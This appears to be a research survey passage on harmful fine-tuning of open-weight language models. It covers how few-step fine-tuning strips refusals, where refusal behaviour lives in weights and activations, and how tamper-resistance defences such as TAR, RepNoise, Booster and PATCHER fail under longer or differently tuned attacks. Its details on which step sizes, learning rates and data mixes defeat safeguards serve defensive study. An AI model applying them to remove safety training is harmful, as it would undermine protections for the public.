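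### Safety training in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues' work on shallow safety training explains why brief fine-tuning can undo it, and the explanation doesn't involve weight norms or curvature. They measured, for each token in harmful answers, the KL divergence between the predictions of safety-trained Llama and Gemma models and those of the pretrained models they came from. This divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability, was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

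Those few tokens are enough to make even a pretrained model look safe. The researchers had the pretrained models continue from the opening words of a refusal:

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B, pretrained | Gemma-7B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% harmful | 85.4% harmful |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A pretrained model can already continue a refusal, because its training text contained many of them, so safety training can succeed by teaching it only to start one. Standard methods rarely train it beyond that, because people rarely write examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. As a result, in the reverse experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed 42.1% of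 harmful answers when given the first five tokens and 57.0% when given the first forty.

One of the two remedies Qi and colleagues propose is to train the model on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. This cut the 42.1% to 2.8% with little loss of general ability. But it made the model only slightly more resistant to later fine-tuning on harmless data, and fine-tuning on harmful data still undid its safety training. So shallowness in this sense can't be the only reason refusals are so easy to remove.

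The other remedy changes the fine-tuning itself. It scales each token's gradient by a weight that depends on how far the model has already moved at that position. If fine-tuning has made a token $r$ times as likely as it was in the original model, the weight is

$$w = \frac{2}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

Training starts with $r=1$ and therefore $w=1$, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its gradient is scaled to 2% of its usual size at $\beta=2$, but to 89% at $\beta=0.1$. As a result, the opening of an answer can change only a little, while the rest can change almost freely.

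For Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time at the start, the results were:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

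The constrained model learned to summarise almost as well, so its weights must have moved a fair distance, yet it kept most of its refusals. This is good evidence that what a run changes matters more than how much it changes. However, the constraint noticeably reduced performance in mathematics, and the method helps only where the developer controls the training. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that later attacks have bypassed defences that act only on the first tokens.

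### Is there a safety direction in the weights?

If refusals had their own directions in weight space, a fine-tuning service could delete the part of each update that lies along them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the directions in which the two differed most. They did the same with models trained only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned on mathematics or harmful examples and measured how much of each update lay in these candidate directions.

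The useful and harmful updates had about the same share of their squared length in the candidate directions, and that share was no higher than in random directions. But keeping only the part of an update in the candidate directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large random part, whether the effect was better mathematics or more harmful answers.

Fine-tuning on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples shows the practical difficulty. It raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harm score from 1.47 to 1.99. When the researchers kept only the part of the update in the top half of the candidate directions, accuracy was 65% and the harm score 1.69, so the model kept about a third of the benefit and two fifths of the harm. Comparing the updates directly also gave no sign of a separate safety region. In the aligned models, the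 useful and harmful updates overlapped more in direction with each other than either did with the alignment update.

This is strong evidence that no region of weight space matters only for safety. It is weaker evidence against the idea that direction matters. Opposite steps along an axis lie in the same subspace, so an overlap measure can't distinguish a step towards refusing from a step away from it.

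The result is also in tension with *AsFT*, in which Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that a model quickly became unsafe when its weights were changed at right angles to the difference between the aligned and unaligned models. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to any given one, and small random changes are mostly harmless. The danger must therefore come from particular directions at right angles to that difference, which the difference itself doesn't identify.

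### Directions in the model's internal signals

Many claims about a "refusal direction" concern a model's activations, the internal signals it computes for each input, and not its weights. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) builds on a 2024 finding that refusals in many open chat models depend on a single direction in the activations. Its method strengthens refusals with a rank-one change to the weights, the simplest change a matrix can undergo. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a related repair that writes the original model's refusal direction back into the fine-tuned model's weights. Refusals may depend on more than one direction, since *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* found a dominant refusal direction in Llama 3 8B and several smaller ones that also contribute. But if so few directions in the activations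 control refusals, a small change to the weights can have a large effect on whether the model refuses.

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) follows such a direction through training. The researchers hypothesize that long early training leaves a model in a dominant state and that safety training moves it only a short way from that state, so later fine-tuning tends to pull it back. They used the training history to define a "reversion direction" in the activations. The cosine of the angle between the model's drift and this direction was 0.43 after one update on harmless data and 0.65 by step 20, which means the direction's share of the drift's squared length rose from about 18% to 42%. When they blocked movement in that direction, harmful answers fell from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance.

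The blocking experiment adds causal evidence to this correlation. The 8.5% that remained must have another cause, unless the starting model was already somewhat harmful. The early cosine is also relevant to the Alignment Instability Condition. A path that starts at right angles to the dangerous direction should drift little along it after one update, but the drift was already substantial. The comparison is only suggestive, because a path can start at right angles in weight space and still change the activations immediately.

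Earlier work on elasticity supports this. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that training a model back to an earlier stage was easier than training it forwards to a later one. Models that had received more safety training also lost it faster when trained on a little opposing data. According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), narrower fine-tuning data strengthens the rebound.

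### Are refusals erased or overridden?

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights rather than erasing it. They measured the loss on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning, and found correlations between the two of 0.85 to 0.99 across three models, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. For specialised data such as code and medical questions, the correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.86.

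The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a change that affects all examples equally doesn't alter a correlation. If fine-tuning made every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, the correlation would be exactly 1, even if the model had stopped refusing. The correlations show that the same harmful examples remain hard or easy for the model to predict, but they don't show that it still refuses.

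The repair method from Bach and colleagues is more persuasive. It looks for a change that raises the loss on harmful examples while barely affecting the task the model has just learned:

$$\Delta = H_{\text{task}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harmful}}$$

Here $H_{\text{task}}$ is the Hessian of the loss on the task. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the change in directions where the task loss curves steeply and enlarges it where that loss is flat. The researchers approximate the inverse from a few recent gradients and apply the method to LoRA adapters, because the full Hessian would be far too large. They report fewer harmful answers and equal or better task performance. This result would be hard to get if refusals and the new task needed opposite changes to the same weights.

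*When Safety Routing Breaks* provides more direct evidence that refusals are still present after fine-tuning. The researchers measured which words each layer of a fine-tuned model favoured in response to a harmful request. The signal for refusing still rose through the later layers, but the signal for complying now rose earlier and higher. Supplying a fixed refusal-style opening halved the rate of unsafe answers without any change to the weights. Both findings fit the account by Qi and colleagues, since a very small change could be enough to switch the start of an answer from refusing to complying.

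### How far safety training moves the weights

If safety training moved the weights only slightly, a short fine-tuning run could undo it by moving them back. The best available measurements are Shiromani's comparisons of released models, but these cover whole stages of post-training, not just safety training. No known study isolates how far safety training alone moves the weights. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) reached safety rates of up to 99.6% by updating only 0.2% of a model's parameters, but the number of parameters updated doesn't measure how far they moved.

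The table compares Shiromani's measurements with the author's estimates for short runs. The estimates assume AdamW and a 4096 by 4096 matrix with a norm of 159, as in the earlier worked example. The last two rows refer to the run by Qi and colleagues that removed most of Llama-2's refusals in six steps.

| Training | Movement relative to the weight norm | Approximate turn | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
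| Supervised fine-tuning by the developer | about 15% | up to 9° | Measured |
| Preference training with DPO | 0.1% or less | 0.06° or less | Measured |
| 100 ordinary fine-tuning steps | 0.3–2.6% | 0.15–1.5° | Estimated |
| Two steps on harmful examples | up to 0.1% | up to 0.06° | Estimated |
| Six steps on harmful examples | up to 0.3% | up to 0.18° | Estimated |

If refusals come mainly from preference training, a handful of fine-tuning steps covers enough distance to reverse it. If they come mainly from supervised fine-tuning, six steps cover at most about a fiftieth of the way back. In that case, the model must be taking a much shorter route to a state that answers harmful requests and keeps nearly everything else it has learned, rather than retracing its path to the state before safety training. The experiments on opening tokens suggest one possible route. A few safety examples restore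 refusals while the weights are still far from where they started, so that route is similarly short.

### Equal distances, different damage

The clearest way to separate direction from distance is to move a model equally far in different directions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They rescaled the weight change from each of several fine-tuning runs to the length of a random change, then tested the model at many points along each direction.

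Random directions did the least harm. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight and established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left the model's score on harmful requests unchanged. That much noise would turn the matrix in the worked example by about 14 degrees. Kim and colleagues saw Llama-2's refusals disappear at a standard deviation of 0.004, so the width of this safe region evidently depends on the model or the test.

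Fine-tuning directions differed greatly in how much damage they did. The direction that turned the model into its official long-context version was about as harmless as a random one. The direction from one epoch of training on Alpaca did damage at a shorter distance. Ten steps on harmful examples produced a direction that destroyed refusals within a very short distance but left mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact. Along the worst direction the researchers found, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they tried.

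Most of each line lies well beyond the point where training stopped. At the learning rate of the 2023 attack, ten steps can change a weight by at most about 0.0005, a twentieth of the size of the random noise. Extending an update that far may cause damage that real training would have corrected along the way. But this can't explain why refusals collapsed along the harmful direction while other abilities survived, because all the tests used the same weights.

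That selective loss depends on which computations an update changes, so the angle alone cannot explain it. For the same reason, the angle alone cannot explain why one set of 100 Alpaca examples did far more harm than another, why refusals survived when Qi and colleagues constrained only the opening of each answer, or why refusals can return before the weights return to their earlier values.

With the same model and data, a larger turn should still do more damage, and how much more would show which version of the directional theory is right. The rescaling test suggested earlier could measure this. After the same few fine-tuning steps, the weights of a copy with half the norm would have turned about twice as far as those of the original. If the copy's safety loss were about four times as large, the updates would be pointing into the sensitive directions from the start. A sixteenfold difference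 would support the bending path that Springer, Lee and colleagues propose.

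## Tamper-resistant safeguards under longer and better-tuned fine-tuning

Developers who release a model's weights cannot control how others fine-tune them, so researchers have proposed dozens of training methods to make safety behaviour hard to remove. Each method prepares the model for a particular kind of attack, such as one that moves the weights only a short distance or lasts only a few steps. If the distance the weights move determined whether safety behaviour survived, these safeguards should hold up to the distance they were trained for and fail beyond it.

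### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) developed the best-known of these methods, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. One version is meant to stop a model from answering questions about hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and another is meant to preserve its refusals.

The hazardous-knowledge version first trains the model so that its internal signals for hazardous text point in random directions. It then repeats the following loop 750 times:

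1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the copy's path, compute a loss that is low if the safeguard still works.
3. Apply the gradient of that loss to the original model, together with a gradient that preserves ordinary abilities.

If $\Delta$ is the movement of the weights in a simulated attack, TAR minimizes

$$a\,\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{safeguard}}(\theta+\Delta)\right] + b\,L_{\text{ability}}(\theta)$$

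where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over simulated attacks, and $a$ and $b$ set the trade-off between the two aims. The movement $\Delta$ itself depends on $\theta$, but tracking that dependence through 64 steps would take too much computation, so TAR treats $\Delta$ as fixed.

How well the safeguard holds up depends heavily on the loss used to train it. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to raise the attacker's loss, that loss rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell. Training the model to stay as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better, keeping the attacker's loss high for all 64 steps.

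They tested the biology version with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Guessing would score 25% on the hazardous questions.

| | Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Four other methods | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, before attack | 70.5% | 29.9–50.4% | 28.1% |
| Hazardous biology, average after attack | 70.5% | 61.3–66.0% | 35.2% |
| General knowledge, before attack | 67.3% | 65.0–65.8% | 54.7% |

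TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model. Before any attack, they succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against the ordinary model.

The individual biology results do not fit a simple distance limit. Most attacks left accuracy near 25%, but the two with the smallest steps brought it back to 60% and 61%. They took as many steps as the others, so they probably moved the weights less than many attacks that failed. The chemistry and cybersecurity versions did not have this weakness.

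### Why the early claims did not hold

The first release of TAR claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested that claim, along with one for RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal signals for harmful questions towards random noise. (Xiangyu Qi also led the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2.)

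They repeated published attacks five times each, changing only the random order of the training data. For each of the three attacks on TAR, the most successful run brought accuracy on hazardous biology questions back above 60%. The original work had reported no recovery for two of those attacks and about 45% accuracy for the third. At two of the three learning rates used against RepNoise, the worst run produced a model about as harmful as the same attack produced from an undefended Llama-2. Switching to a widely used training program made the attacks even more reliable.

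Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the discrepancy to a software library that had overridden their random seeds, so their tests used only data orders that had already occurred in TAR's training. They also found hazardous material in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. After they fixed both problems and retrained the models, the models still resisted nearly all the attacks for 500 steps, whatever the data order. Results varied between 500 and 1,000 steps. In the published paper, they claim resistance over hundreds of steps, not thousands. Since the repeated attacks lasted 1,000 steps, both sets of results could be correct.

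Qi and colleagues also looked at why some attacks on TAR failed. In the first few steps, the gradients were extremely large and the loss rose sharply. The researchers suspect that this instability caused oversized updates that ruined the model, because TAR's resistance largely disappeared in runs that started more steadily.

The geometry suggests a slightly different explanation, though this is the author's inference. Under AdamW, a very large gradient should not by itself produce a longer step. TAR may instead leave the model where the attacker's loss curves so sharply that a step of ordinary length overshoots. Smaller steps would not overshoot, which would also explain why the two small-step attacks on the biology version succeeded. If so, TAR limits the size of each step rather than the total distance the model can move, and attackers choose their own step size.

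Neither method seems to have removed the knowledge it targeted. In both cases, fine-tuning on data without any of the restricted material brought much of that knowledge back.

### What the defences assume

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, into four templates according to the loss each minimizes. It tests six defences, none of which uses information removal.

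| Template | What the training prepares for | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Bounded changes to the weights or internal signals | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| Information removal | Attacks that reuse the model's existing signals for harmful content | None |
| Look-ahead | A short simulated attack | Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | Attacks in which learning to be harmful also damages general ability | SDD |

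Most of these methods are designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, but CTRAP and SDD are designed to leave the attacker with a useless model. CTRAP simulates one harmful fine-tuning step and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversations with a fixed error token. SDD trains the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, in the hope that unlearning this habit will also damage its ability to follow instructions.

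Only a few of the fifteen defenses explicitly assume that an attack moves the weights by a bounded amount. VAA and SAM-unlearning train the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights, and VAA focuses more on the safety examples where the model is currently weakest. Vaccine perturbs the model's activations instead of its weights. Booster limits how much one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning can lower the loss on harmful answers.

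*Antibody* has the clearest boundary. It measures how far the loss on harmful answers could fall within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights,

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

and trains the model to make this drop small. In practice it estimates the minimum by taking a single step of length $\rho$.

An attack can move the weights out of such a region in very few steps. At a learning rate of 0.00001, one AdamW step on all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model can be about 0.84 long, by the author's calculation, so a region of radius 1 would cover only a step or two. A larger weight norm would not delay the exit, because the length of AdamW's steps does not depend on the norm. But the protection could extend past the boundary, since the loss may stay flat well beyond the region used in training.

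*Antibody* acknowledges that defences applied before fine-tuning may fail if the fine-tuning uses many steps or a high learning rate. It adds a second stage that reduces the influence of harmful examples during fine-tuning. Only a company running the fine-tuning can apply this stage.

### Three epochs of the same attack

Zloczower and colleagues applied the six defences to four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They then fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples for three epochs at each of three learning rates spanning a tenfold range. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each of the 72 runs. Harmfulness was the average score on StrongREJECT, which rates answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they are for a harmful request.

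In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The rise averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

Some runs turned out differently, or damaged the model along the way. These are examples at the highest learning rate:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
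|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | peak of 0.363, ending at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear success, because harmfulness stayed low at all three learning rates. However, the defense greatly reduced Zephyr's general ability, which was 0.664 without it. VAA on Qwen3 also limited the damage in a sense, because the attacked model was moderately harmful but did only about as well as guessing on multiple-choice questions.

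The count of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence against the defences than it seems, because each run used a single random seed, the smallest rise in harmfulness was only 0.022, and a defence could still be worthwhile if harmfulness rose much less than in an undefended model. The comparison on Llama-3.1 is stronger evidence against them, because there they made almost no difference to the final result.

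Zloczower and colleagues argue that continued training moves a model out of the region its defence was built for. They did not measure how far the weights moved, and the timing only partly supports this explanation. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, after about as much training as in the undefended model. Many of the defences therefore barely delayed the attack, rather than resisting it for a long time and then failing.

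Their runs could directly test whether a defence fails at a particular distance. If it does, its harmfulness curves for the three learning rates should line up when plotted against the distance the weights have moved. If the curves line up better against the number of training examples, a distance limit probably doesn't explain the failure.

### A search over training settings

Training for longer is only one way to strengthen an attack. The search over training settings that Hossain and colleagues ran for TamperBench covered nine kinds of tampering, eight of which change the weights. (The ninth disturbs the model's internal signals while it is answering.)

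For each of the 21 models, the worst result exceeded 0.74 on StrongREJECT, even counting only results that preserved most of the model's general ability. Undefended models of 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across malicious attacks. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt, was the most effective attack on 14 models, but only slightly more effective than ordinary harmful fine-tuning. In a smaller set of tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as vulnerable as their 8-billion-parameter relatives, or more so.

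The effect of post-training differed between model families. After malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its pretrained version. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models usually ended up slightly more harmful than the pretrained ones. They refused about as often, but their harmful answers were better written. A harmfulness score can therefore rise because a model is more competent, even if its refusals are no weaker.

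Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied them to three models. Booster, SDD and two others changed average harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by no more than 0.04. Two more cut the Llama models' scores on a demanding knowledge test from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, yet attacks still made those models harmful. TAR lowered average harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

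The version of TAR released by its developers did better, lowering the worst result by 0.12. But before any attack, it scored 0.18 on the same knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of that drop, and wrong answers for the rest.

These defences may have been designed for weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues created an attack with at most 64 steps and very little harmful data, and tuned two defences against it. Booster then cut harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the pretrained Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was still 0.82 or above with every tuned defence.

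This is the clearest evidence that a defence can work within the limits it was designed for and fail outside them. But the stronger attack also used a much larger share of harmful data, and the earlier comparisons between datasets suggest that this alone could make a large difference. The result therefore does not show that distance is the relevant limit.

### Scoring the whole path

Comparing a model only before and after an attack hides how long the safeguard lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore test models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and combine the results into a "tamper resistance integral":

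$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{safety}(t)\times\text{ability}(t)\,dt$$

Here safety is the error rate on hazardous biology questions, and ability is the average accuracy on three general tests. Because the two are multiplied, a model cannot score well by being safe at one step and capable at another. The published scores are all below 1, so they are evidently averages over the steps rather than sums.

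Of the eleven models tested, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini came first with 0.358, and TAR came last with 0.145. Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs the model's internal signals during training, scored 0.321, while the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. With only 100 questions per test, that 0.005 difference means little.

A model can score well on the integral because it knows little biology as well as because it resists fine-tuning. A model that correctly answered half of the biology questions and 70% of the general ones throughout would score 0.35, close to the top, even if it had never had a safeguard. Phi-3-mini may therefore rank first more because of gaps in its knowledge than because of resistance. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected training data could explain the result.

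TAR's last place also needs careful interpretation. Its average error rate on the biology questions was 91.7%, and its accuracy on the general tests was 14.4%. Both results are worse than random guessing among four options, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers. It had become nearly useless for both harmful and harmless questions. That might still hinder an attacker, but Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that it could also hurt ordinary users whose data happened to contain restricted material.

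The curves behind the integral are more informative than the final score. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack, which a steadily growing distance from the original weights would not by itself explain.

### Longer simulated attacks

Defenders' most promising response is to simulate stronger attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues had already tested TAR with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and found that training against longer attacks made the model resist for longer. But TAR starts a new simulated attack for every update to the defended model, so simulating long attacks takes a lot of computation.

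*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a more economical method called PATCHER. It drops the assumption that the weights can move only a bounded distance. In each round, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then reuses that change for 1,000 steps of safety training with the loss

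$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, training teaches the model to refuse both with and without the attacker's change. After 15 rounds, training has taken about 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, which is slightly less time than TAR takes.

The researchers tested PATCHER mainly on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with attacks that trained all its weights for 2,000 steps. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the attacked models answered, which the author averaged over three sets of requests.

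| Safety training | Harmful data from the same source as in the defence's training | A second source | A third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.1% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Booster | 54.9% | 57.5% | 58.5% |
| TAR | 88.1% | 85.1% | 88.8% |
| PATCHER | 20.9% | 34.6% | 48.1% |

PATCHER clearly helps when the attacker's data resembles the data used in the simulation, and helps much less when it does not. Its advantage also shrank as the attacker's dataset grew. TAR did far worse here than ordinary safety training. Hossain and colleagues did not find this, so this version of TAR may have been poorly configured.

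The attack was nearly seven times as long as the simulated ones and used the same learning rate, so it should have moved the weights between 2.6 and 6.7 times as far, depending on how consistent its gradients were. PATCHER still helped, which suggests that resistance can persist after the weights move further than they did in training. TAR's results also suggest this, since its biology version was trained on 64-step attacks and withstood most 500-step ones.

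However, the attack was closer to PATCHER's simulated attacks than its length suggests, because four fifths of the data were harmless mathematics problems. The attacked model saw about 1,600 harmful examples, counting repeats, while each simulated attack used 1,200. The researchers report that PATCHER also withstands other numbers of steps and other proportions of harmful data. PATCHER was not among the defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested.

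PATCHER's theory offers no protection against an attacker with unlimited time. It concerns the relative error $\sigma$ in the gradient that trains the defence. If the simulated attack lasts $m$ steps and the real one lasts $n$ steps, with $n$ at least as large as $m$, then for a small learning rate $\eta$, approximately,

$$\sigma \lesssim \eta K_a n + \eta K_d G\,(n-m)$$

Here $K_a$ and $K_d$ bound the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's losses, and $G$ bounds the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. A longer simulation shrinks the second term, but the first still grows with the length of the real attack. If $\sigma$ can exceed 1, the theory no longer guarantees that a training step improves the defence. A higher learning rate for the attacker has the same effect as more steps.

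Increasing the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps made PATCHER much more effective, but going beyond 300 added little. The researchers also measured how far each simulated attack moved the weights, so this is the only one of these studies to compare resistance with distance. But the distance changed with the number of steps, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. Repeating it with a fixed number of steps and a range of learning rates would separate them.

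### The missing measurements of norm and learning rate

None of these studies relates tamper resistance to a model's weight norm or to the learning rate at the end of its pretraining. The defences also train the model further, which could change its norm or sharpness, so a comparison between defended and undefended models would have to measure both.

TamperBench's final scores cannot show an effect of the norm either, because the search over learning rates cancels most of it. The learning rates that the search picked could show one, and anyone can measure the norms of all 21 models because their weights are public. If the geometric explanation is right about step size, then when all the weights are trained, a model with twice the norm of another of the same design should need about twice the learning rate to produce the most harmful result.
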